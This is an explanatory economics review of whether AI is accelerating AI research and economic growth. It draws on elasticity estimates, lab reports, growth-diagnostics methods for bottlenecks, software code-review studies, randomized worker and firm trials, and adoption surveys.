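They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, the firms used more computing power per employee. How strongly the firms responded to the price change indicates how easily one input replaces the other. In the baseline specification, which counts raw computing power, σ is 2.58, well above the threshold.

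The other specification counts the experiments a firm can run at nearly the scale of its largest models. Those models have grown so fast that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though computing itself has become cheaper. Firms still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which suggests that they could not easily replace experiments with more staff. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

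The data are not good enough to show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing by firm and year, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing used for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development computing and final training runs only 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would not distort σ if the true ratio stayed constant over time, but nobody has shown that it did. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the specification with frontier experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

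The baseline result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing. When they change that calculation, the baseline σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of one, although the margin of error includes one. They nevertheless describe the results of their alternative tests as qualitatively similar.

Better evidence would require the companies' help. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

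### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration without more human researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per point of AI capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks on one scale. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

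To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models that are 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies of the earlier generation found no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even this estimate is too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would amount to 2 to 4 percent per point.

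But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 19 percent, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Tadepalli divides the condition in two. AI must take over research tasks quickly enough, and the cost of running it on tasks it can already do must fall quickly enough. If that cost falls too slowly, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks and cannot supply enough labour for any of them. The return for each part must exceed one. Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for taking over tasks (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for cheaper operation (interval 0.45 to 2.52).

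Both conditions hold in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The simulations leave out the computing power needed for experiments, so if Whitfill and Wu's estimate with frontier experiments is right, the loop could stall even when both conditions hold.

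The greatest uncertainty is how fast AI becomes more efficient. One of the four estimates Tadepalli combines comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of it came from changes that pay off more at larger scale, and only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If the smaller figure applied to a company with a fixed stock of chips, the return would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07, far too low for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues are less pessimistic. They suggest that researchers may have looked for methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year, and that with a fixed supply they might have found other kinds of improvement.

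### What laboratories report

AI companies can observe parts of this loop directly, but most of their published figures measure activity. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures show that the labs use AI heavily in research, but not that each generation of models arrives sooner or improves more than it otherwise would.

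Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. According to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed human work. The share of changes that engineers delegated entirely to AI rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. People still chose research directions, designed experiments and diagnosed training problems, tasks that could become weak links.

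The lab's finding rests on a survey of 12 senior staff and an internal index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, 30 percent faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, so there could have been no acceleration or a fairly large one. The Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more investment and computing power.

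At the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was driving the recent leap in capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). He gave no figure for the size of the effect, according to *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (unwire.hk, 2026).

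Both accounts may be true. Google released further models between October and the interview, and AI's contribution may have grown in those weeks. AI could also produce much of a lab's progress without speeding it up, if it only makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. The October report deserves more weight for now, because it contains measurements that others can examine, and Kavukcuoglu was promoting a company that had just regained ground on its rivals. But a company also has some reason to describe a risk as low in a safety report, and a survey of 12 insiders is a weak check on that.

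### Telling the models apart

If AI companies fully automated software research, growth statistics would soon help distinguish between the models, because Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches a singularity within six years, while growth in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation is still only about 2.5 percent in 2075. Until then, evidence from within AI research is more useful than growth statistics.

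In the models of acceleration, a fixed number of human researchers and chips produces faster and faster progress. If some weak links are permanent, progress from the same inputs should eventually slow. These predictions are hard to test while companies keep adding researchers and chips. Staff at leading labs have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's AI chips about 3.3-fold, so more frequent releases of new AI models may reflect more spending. To test the predictions, an analyst would have to compare progress with the growth of inputs.

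Research budgets could also reveal a bottleneck, but companies do not publish the share they spend on experiments. If experiments are a weak link, that share should grow as AI labour becomes abundant, much as nursing's does in Baumol's example.

The tasks that people still do may be the best evidence about bottlenecks. Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 categories and rated how far it has automated each one, but according to Tadepalli it publishes only aggregate shares. With the rating for each category, outsiders could see whether the same few remain hard to automate year after year.

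Even a clear acceleration might be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training a model requires two processes and AI can improve only one. If the processes start with equal costs, making one free can at most double overall efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while, then slow as the other process became the bottleneck. Some algorithms also have a maximum efficiency, so one that already runs at 50 percent of it can improve at most twofold.

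Even a lasting acceleration in AI research would not show that economic growth had changed course. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. AI research could accelerate with narrow capabilities alone. AI might advance very quickly in software, mathematics and games, because computers can check the answers, but slowly in work where success is harder to judge.

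The economic loop does not have to depend on GDP growth at first. An AI company can buy more chips with its own revenue or investors' money, so research spending can rise quickly while the rest of the economy changes little.

The weak-links formula implies that even unlimited productivity in software would raise total US output by only 2 percent at a σ of 0.5. Spread over five years, that gain would add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. AI would also have to take over scarce tasks outside software for the whole economy to accelerate.

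## How to list bottlenecks and test which ones bind

Unlimited software alone would raise total output only a little, so a lasting change in growth depends on other work that remains scarce. Writers on AI have proposed many possible bottlenecks, from power stations to medical regulators. Almost everything an economy uses is scarce to some degree, so such lists are easy to write and prove little. Economists need to define a bottleneck and then find evidence of which candidates limit output now.

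### What counts as a bottleneck

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) calls a kind of work a bottleneck if, as the economy grows without limit, either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without limit. All other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include energy production, logistics, science and national security, while the supplementary examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics. These are only illustrations, since the boundary depends on what people will want and which alternatives they will have.

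Restrepo then supposes that AI can in principle do every kind of work and that computing power keeps growing. In the long run, machines take over all the bottleneck work, and output grows at the same rate as computing power. If only people did some essential task while everything else expanded, one more unit of that task would become so valuable that computers would be worth using for it, however inefficient they were.

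This definition is wider than the idea of a weak link, because it includes work that becomes ever more valuable without stopping growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) gives an example. The paradox is that movement and perception, which people find easy, take far more computation than logic does. In one version of the model, machines can never do some essential physical work, and the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is one. If each kind of work earns half of all income and computing power grows by 20 percent a year, output grows by 10 percent a year, even if the workforce stays the same size and never improves. Physical work is a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition because its wages also rise by 10 percent a year forever, yet many people would call the economy's growth rate transformative.

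The definition also concerns the distant future, so generating electricity counts as a bottleneck even in a country with idle power stations, where more electricity would add nothing to output this year.

### Finding the constraint that binds

Development economists advising poor countries with dozens of problems at once needed a more practical idea. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) urged governments to look for the binding constraint, the one whose removal would help most. In their framework, each constraint's shadow price is the gain from loosening it slightly.

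A software team might write 30 changes a day but be able to check only 20. Checking one more would let it release one more, so the shadow price of checking is one change. Writing one more would only lengthen the queue, so the shadow price of writing is zero. An AI tool that doubled the team's writing would add nothing to its output. If the team could check 35 changes, it would release all 30, and writing would become the binding constraint.

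The size of a shortage is a poor guide to its shadow price. Brazil and El Salvador both saved little in the 1990s. Savings were expensive in Brazil, where the inflation-adjusted overnight interest rate was above 30 percent in 1998. El Salvador's banks had more money than local borrowers wanted and lent some of it to firms in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans working abroad sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not rise. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a lack of savings was holding back Brazil but not El Salvador.

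Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, developed this reasoning into a general method. According to Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, they look for four signs that a constraint binds:

- Its shadow price is high, which may appear as a high market price or, where nobody charges a price, as a long queue.
- Output moves noticeably when the constraint loosens or tightens.
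- People and firms are trying to get around it, often at some expense.
- Those who depend on it less do better than those who depend on it more.

An analyst therefore has to decide in advance what evidence they would expect to see if each obstacle were binding, and then check for it. Rodrik (2010), in *Diagnostics before Prescription*, concedes that the evidence is rarely decisive, but finds that it can often narrow a long list of failures to a few serious candidates.

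### Eight candidates

The table applies this method to the obstacles mentioned most often in writing about AI. It lists them roughly in order from what AI needs to who buys its output, not by importance.

| Candidate | How it could limit output | What would suggest that it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and electricity | AI labour needs chips, and chips need power | Chip rental prices rise although supply is growing; data-centre owners build their own power stations |
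| Physical work and robots | AI can design a building, but someone has to build it | Pay in manual trades pulls ahead of office pay |
| Experiments and elapsed time | Cells, materials and patients take time to respond | Queues for laboratories lengthen; fields that can test ideas on a computer pull ahead |
| Human review and verification | People must check AI's work before others rely on it | Unchecked work piles up; firms automate the checking or skip it |
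| Regulation and liability | The law requires a permit, or a person who answers for mistakes | The same product spreads faster where rules are lighter |
| Reorganisation of firms | Old systems and divisions of labour prevent firms from using what AI produces | New firms and units gain more than old ones from the same tools |
| Finance | Equipment and reorganisation cost money before they earn any | Good projects go without funds although firms offer high returns |
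| Demand | Customers may not want more of what AI makes cheap | Supply grows and prices fall, but use hardly rises |

For computing power, Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers can together perform about 10^21. If replacing a person took as much computation as a brain performs, all those computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. These figures show how much the ceiling depends on the computation needed per task, but they do not give the real ceiling, because language models do many tasks with far less computation than a brain performs.

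Some direct evidence comes from AI research, where computing power may limit the number of experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written in early 2025, quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the programme would move perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power. A speedup that large would clearly show that computing power is a binding constraint, but the estimate is one insider's guess.

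Bara estimates that a robot needs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for skilled handling or navigation. World AI computing capacity in 2025 was about 10^22 operations a second, enough to run between 10,000 and 10 million such robots if they used all of it. In an illustrative calculation by Bara, computers could replace half a million workers at cognitive tasks after 11.5 years but at physical tasks only after 92. The calculation assumes that computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips recently has, the 92 years would shrink to about 15. The calculation therefore gives a reason to expect physical work to take longer to automate, but it is of little use for estimating how long.

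Experiments are a likely constraint on science. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that when AI makes reasoning abundant, researchers still have to choose which ideas to test. Google's Co-Scientist, for example, uses AI agents to debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, but human experts chose which ones to test in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers and describes checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck.

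A growing backlog of untested hypotheses would, on its own, be weak evidence that testing is now the bottleneck in science, because AI makes hypotheses much easier to produce. For example, a scientist might once have had ten ideas a year and tested five, and now have fifty and still test five. Her backlog now grows by 45 ideas a year instead of 5, but laboratory capacity limited her before as well. She may even discover more than she used to, because she can pick the best five ideas out of fifty.

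Lippolis describes the logic of growth diagnostics as Bayesian, meaning that a symptom is evidence of a binding constraint only to the extent that it is more common when the constraint binds than when it does not. Suppose an analyst sees a 30 percent chance that laboratory capacity limits a field, and expects growing backlogs in 80 percent of fields with that limit and 50 percent of fields without it. Finding a growing backlog then raises her estimate only to 41 percent. She would learn much more if a funder gave randomly chosen scientists extra laboratory time and counted what they discovered.

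More laboratories would not always help. A trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, however many other trials run beside it.

Regulation is hard to test because permission has no market price. Inference Magazine expects that someone will still have to be liable for what AI systems do, so many workers will manage teams of AI agents instead of losing their jobs. This is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much output the rules prevent. Comparing the same AI product in places with different rules would give better evidence, provided the places did not also differ in other ways that affect its use.

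*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, makes a broader argument about firms. It describes work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who studied more than four decades of data on US firms and found that ideas had not become harder to find. If anything, firms got more ideas for each dollar of research, and their ability to turn ideas into growth stayed fairly stable. Growth weakened because of trends that affected all firms, whatever their ideas. EIG suggests several possible causes, including an ageing population, political influence by large incumbents, and the slower spread of good methods from leading firms to the rest.

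If Fort and colleagues are right, a shortage of ideas is not a binding constraint on growth, so more ideas from AI would not raise it. Their finding conflicts with the usual view that ideas are getting harder to find. The standard example is that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as much research as in 1971. However, Fort and colleagues follow patents and the growth of firms, while the transistor figure tracks a single technology. A company can keep turning patents into sales even if each technical improvement takes its engineers more effort.

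Finance does not seem to have held back the largest AI companies. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in 2025, according to Inference Magazine. A lack of finance may still limit smaller firms that want to reorganise around AI, but this is hard to establish. Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues report in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth* that a finance constraint is often difficult to disprove, based on more than a decade of growth diagnostics. When a bank refuses a loan, for instance, the reason may be a shortage of money or a poor project.

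### From written code to software that people use

The evidence on human review and demand is better because software production leaves a record at almost every stage. A developer writes lines of code in files and saves related changes as a commit. She then asks colleagues to accept the changes into the project by submitting a pull request. The team later publishes a new version, called a release.

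In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers in the week of adoption might have been using AI privately. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that finish a task on their own. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

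| Stage | Activity after adoption (before = 1) | Change relative to the stage above |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 0.23 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 0.72 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 0.89 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 0.87 |

With AI, a developer who used to make 100 commits for every 10 releases would now make 280 commits and 13 releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to weak links, because AI produces code quickly but people still have to review, test and publish it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. With that elasticity and equal cost shares, the weak-links formula implies that unlimited output from one stage would raise output at the next by only 26 percent.

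The numbers fit this explanation but do not prove it. The gains shrink by far the most between lines of code and files, before a colleague has reviewed anything, and some of that drop may only mean that AI writes longer code. The elasticity is not independent evidence, because Demirer and colleagues calculated it from the same shrinking gains.

The comparison between 180 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases is also somewhat unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, MIT Sloan's summary of the study, that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because those agents cannot publish software directly. Their commits do count towards the 180 percent, and without them commits rise by about 140 percent, still far more than releases. A release can also contain any number of changes, so a team that publishes every Friday could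 ship twice as much software without any more releases.

Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people used the new software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly in Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not increase in any of the four marketplaces. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

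Two bottlenecks could explain the flat downloads. If the additional apps are poor, the bottleneck is still human work such as testing and polishing. If they are good but people have not found them yet, the bottleneck is on the customers' side. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. They also have no figures for software that companies buy or write for themselves, so the flat downloads do not show that the additional code is useless.

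*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows more of what happened at the review stage. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company, whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of accepted pull requests within twelve months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

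AI may not have caused all of that doubling. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier records and with coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same month. They estimated a gain of 46 percent at the level of use reached by April 2026. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on AI spending. Average monthly spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, so computing power was probably not the bottleneck for these developers.

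Review came under much more pressure, because the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

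For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 after it. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, a factor of 1.7, which is only slightly more than the growth in reviewers. The number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Careful human review therefore remained scarce, but the company accepted most of the additional code without it.

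This is good evidence that review was a binding constraint under the company's old rules. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle, and those written with AI took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to acceptance than the same developer's other work. The company also put effort into bypassing human review with AI reviewers and automatic approval. Other developers may also be using AI to ease the constraint. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 percent of survey respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and its interviews suggest that rising volume may have been one reason.

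Bypassing human review does not seem to have let through many serious errors. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues could not measure security flaws, breakdowns or how hard the code will be to maintain, so problems may appear later. They also had no figures for revenue or customer use, so the accepted changes may have run into a lack of demand, as the apps that nobody downloaded did.

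The company's older code also appears to be a constraint. Adopting AI raised the number of pull requests by 44 percent in projects created since 2022 but by only about 12 percent in older ones, a gain that was not statistically significant. The same developers with the same tools did better where they depended less on old systems, which is one of the four signs of a binding constraint. The newer projects also used more modern programming technology, so the age of the code may not fully explain the difference.

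### Why the list is never finished

Nobody can show that a list of bottlenecks is complete. Hausmann and colleagues consider the full list of an economy's distortions unknowable, so they start with broad causes of growth, such as investment and education, and look for specific obstacles only where one of these seems to be lacking. A list can miss even an important constraint. Fort and colleagues, for example, found that something slows the growth of all firms, but their study does not identify it.

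The items also overlap. A finished data centre may stand idle because the local grid cannot supply it, and the power company may be waiting for a permit, a loan or enough electricians. Counting electricity, the permit, the loan and the electricians as separate bottlenecks would count one delay four times, while recording only the price of electricity would not show which obstacle to remove. Lippolis reports another difficulty, raised by the economists Philippe Aghion and Steven Durlauf: growth diagnostics cannot deal with cases where an input lacks both supply and demand. In a region with no laboratory robots and no scientists trained to use them, neither would have a high price, although the two together might be very productive.

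Removing one constraint exposes the next. Hausmann and colleagues describe how the Dominican Republic grew very fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Its weak institutions had mattered little while growth was low, but their shadow price rose as the economy expanded. Lippolis doubts that any method can predict which constraint will bind later. This is a serious limitation for AI, because the longer-term forecasts depend on constraints that may have a shadow price of zero today.

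People who agree on the obstacles can still disagree widely about growth. Inference Magazine lists computing power, slow experiments, liability and work that needs a person's physical presence, but still forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, weak links limit the increase to about half a point by 2075. The forecasts differ because they make different assumptions about how fast AI takes over tasks and how easily the economy can substitute between them, which a list of obstacles doesn't cover.

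A list of bottlenecks can therefore help explain why growth is slow, or where an expansion is likely to stall, but it cannot show whether an inflection has happened. Some constraint always has the highest shadow price, whether an economy grows by 30 percent a year or not at all. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review was a bottleneck in the same months that output per developer doubled.

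## Worker experiments and company surveys

At the company where output per developer doubled, He and colleagues found that output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI, kept growing with practice, and doubled only after roughly nine months of use. But the developers chose when to start, so other changes may explain part of the gain. For example, if a developer moved to an easier project just as she began using AI heavily, AI would appear to have made her faster.

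Randomly assigning who may use AI solves that problem, because easy projects should then turn up about equally often in both groups. Early trials with programmers established this method for generative AI, and recent trials apply it to harder questions.

### Trials with individual workers

In a trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) asked 57 experienced programmers to propose tasks from their own open-source projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task, and collected data on more than 800 tasks.

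An earlier METR trial, in the first half of 2025, found that AI made tasks take 19 percent longer. Ten of its participants returned for the new trial, where AI cut their time per task by 18 percent, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For the 47 new participants, the cut was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

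METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Trials can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has nine 10-hour tasks, on which AI saves 5 percent, and one 20-hour job that AI cuts to 2 hours. AI would reduce her total from 110 hours to 87.5, a saving of about 20 percent. If she keeps the 20-hour job out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5 percent. As AI improves and its effect becomes more important, fewer people will agree to work without it, making this kind of trial less accurate.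 METR also had trouble recording working time, because developers often did something else while an AI agent was running.

Researchers can avoid the selection of tasks by setting the task themselves. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem typical of office work and paid them based on their performance. AI improved performance at every level of education, and it helped less educated people most. In a follow-up exercise without AI, education still affected the results, so people with less schooling had not simply caught up. This comparison is cleaner than METR's, but an online exercise cannot show how much of a real job consists of such problems, or what an employer would gain if staff solved them better.

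### A trial with whole firms

A worker who finishes tasks faster does not necessarily make the firm more productive. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, tested the effect on firms directly, with 515 fast-growing startups. All of them received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for using them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general business practice, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

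The startups that saw the cases found 44 percent more uses for AI than the other group and completed 12 percent more tasks. They were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They did not want to hire more people, and they sought 39.5 percent less outside capital.

Counting tasks would have missed most of this effect. However, the top tenth of firms had the largest revenue gains, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical startup would gain. Young firms also start from very little. One went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme, which is hardly comparable with doubling an established company's sales. Because both groups had AI, the trial measures the value of knowing where to use it, which is only part of what AI contributes.

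Advice from AI does not always help a business. In a field experiment described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, researchers gave a randomly chosen group of Kenyan entrepreneurs an adviser built on GPT-4, which is much older than today's models. They found no statistically significant effect on business performance.

Trials like these show that AI can raise output in particular tasks, and that some firms can turn the extra output into sales. Researchers have to survey a much wider range of firms to find out how common such gains are.

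### What executives report

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 senior financial executives, most of them at the end of 2025. The team includes economists from the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker, and then, separately, how much it had changed revenue and employment. From the last two answers they calculated an implied gain:

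implied gain in output per worker = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

For example, if AI raised a firm's revenue by 1 percent and left its staff unchanged, the implied gain in output per worker is 1 percent, even if the executive estimated it at 3 percent.

| Average gain from AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as executives reported it | 1.8 percent | 3.0 percent |
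| Output per worker, implied by revenue and employment | 0.6 percent | 1.8 percent |
| TFP, implied by revenue, employment and capital | 0.5 percent | 1.5 percent |

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between the reported and implied gains probably reflects a delay. A firm may work better this year but earn more from it only next year. The implied gain for 2026 matches the reported gain for 2025, but the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, so the match shows only that they expect the revenue to arrive.

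The gap may also arise because executives overrate a technology they have just paid for, or because firms pass their savings on to customers through lower prices, so that output rises but revenue does not. The implied gain itself rests on executives' opinions about how much of their revenue is due to AI. Baslandze and colleagues asked for answers in ranges, such as 1 to 5 percent, and counted "little to no change" as zero, so the measure misses very small gains. At least three-quarters of the firms had no implied gain in 2025.

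The consulting firm McKinsey found a similar gap between personal and company results in its May and June survey of 1,719 people, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of those who used AI in their own jobs, 80 percent said it had made them more productive, but only 37 percent of respondents said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. The latter share was about the same in 2025, at 39 percent (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). Meanwhile, the share of AI-using organisations rolling it out across the enterprise rose from 38 to 44 percent.

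The 80 percent figure is weak evidence because people were judging themselves, which METR has found to be unreliable for programmers, and 72 percent of respondents were executives or senior managers. The profit figure is better evidence, but it measures something other than productivity. A bakery that spends less time on paperwork makes more profit, but if every bakery does the same, competition may push down the price of bread and pass the benefit to customers.

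Asking whether AI has had any effect on profit also doesn't show whether the effect grew at firms that already had one. But the share of respondents who attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant also held steady, at about 6 percent, so large gains in profit had not become noticeably more common.

### Why adoption rates differ

Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. Official figures are far lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of US businesses using AI at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. Federal Reserve economist Jeffrey Allen compares three surveys in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026):

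| What the survey counts | Rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI | 18 percent | December 2025 |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41 percent | November 2025 |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 78 percent | November 2025 |

All three rates can be right at once. Suppose a town has nine shops with 10 workers each and one company with 110. The company and one of the shops use AI, so 20 percent of firms use it. Those two employ 120 of the town's 200 workers, so 60 percent of workers work for a firm that uses AI. If 80 workers use it themselves, the rate among workers is 40 percent. Employment in the US is even more concentrated in large firms. About 95 percent of firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9 percent with 250 or more employ 56 percent of workers.

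Allen thinks differences of this kind matter most, but they cannot explain the whole gap. Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) reports that weighting the Census Bureau's answers by employment raises the rate only to 32 percent. That is far below the 78 percent from the survey of executives, which is also weighted by employment. Executives may be counting trivial uses, or may feel pressure to say their firm has adopted AI.

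Survey wording also affects the measured adoption rate. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which leaves out marketing and accounting. When it expanded the question to cover any business function, the rate rose from about 10 to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Anyone who overlooked the new wording would mistake the increase for a sudden surge in adoption. The choice of sample can raise the rate much further. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a rate of 86 percent among small firms whose owners had all attended a Goldman Sachs business programme. Only 15 percent of these firms had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

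Estimating AI's effect on the economy requires knowing how much work people do with it, not just how many people use it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, US workers saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation and reported which they performed and which of those they regularly did with AI's help. By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI in their jobs. The task with the highest rate of AI use was reading documents for technical information, at 61 percent, and the distribution of rates across tasks implies an average of about 20 percent.

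*AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall* (Richter, 2026) cites Google's finding, based on its records, that people use AI for 21 percent of tasks in the median occupation with any AI use. This figure measures the range of tasks within an occupation, not the share of workers who do them with AI, so its closeness to 20 percent is partly a coincidence. Both figures still support Bick and colleagues' description of adoption as "widespread but shallow".

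### Adding up the gains

To turn such figures into an effect on the whole economy, economists multiply three numbers:

gain in TFP = share of work that AI can help with × share of that work for which firms use it × cost saved where they use it

Bick and colleagues present a similar calculation for each task. The saving has to be a share of the total cost of the work, including equipment and buildings. If AI saves 40 percent of the labour and labour is 60 percent of the cost, the saving is 24 percent.

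| | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can help with | 20 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work for which firms use it after ten years | 23 percent | 60 percent |
| Cost saved where they use it | 14.4 percent | 24 percent |
| Total gain in TFP | 0.66 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Gain per year over ten years | 0.07 points | 0.7 points |

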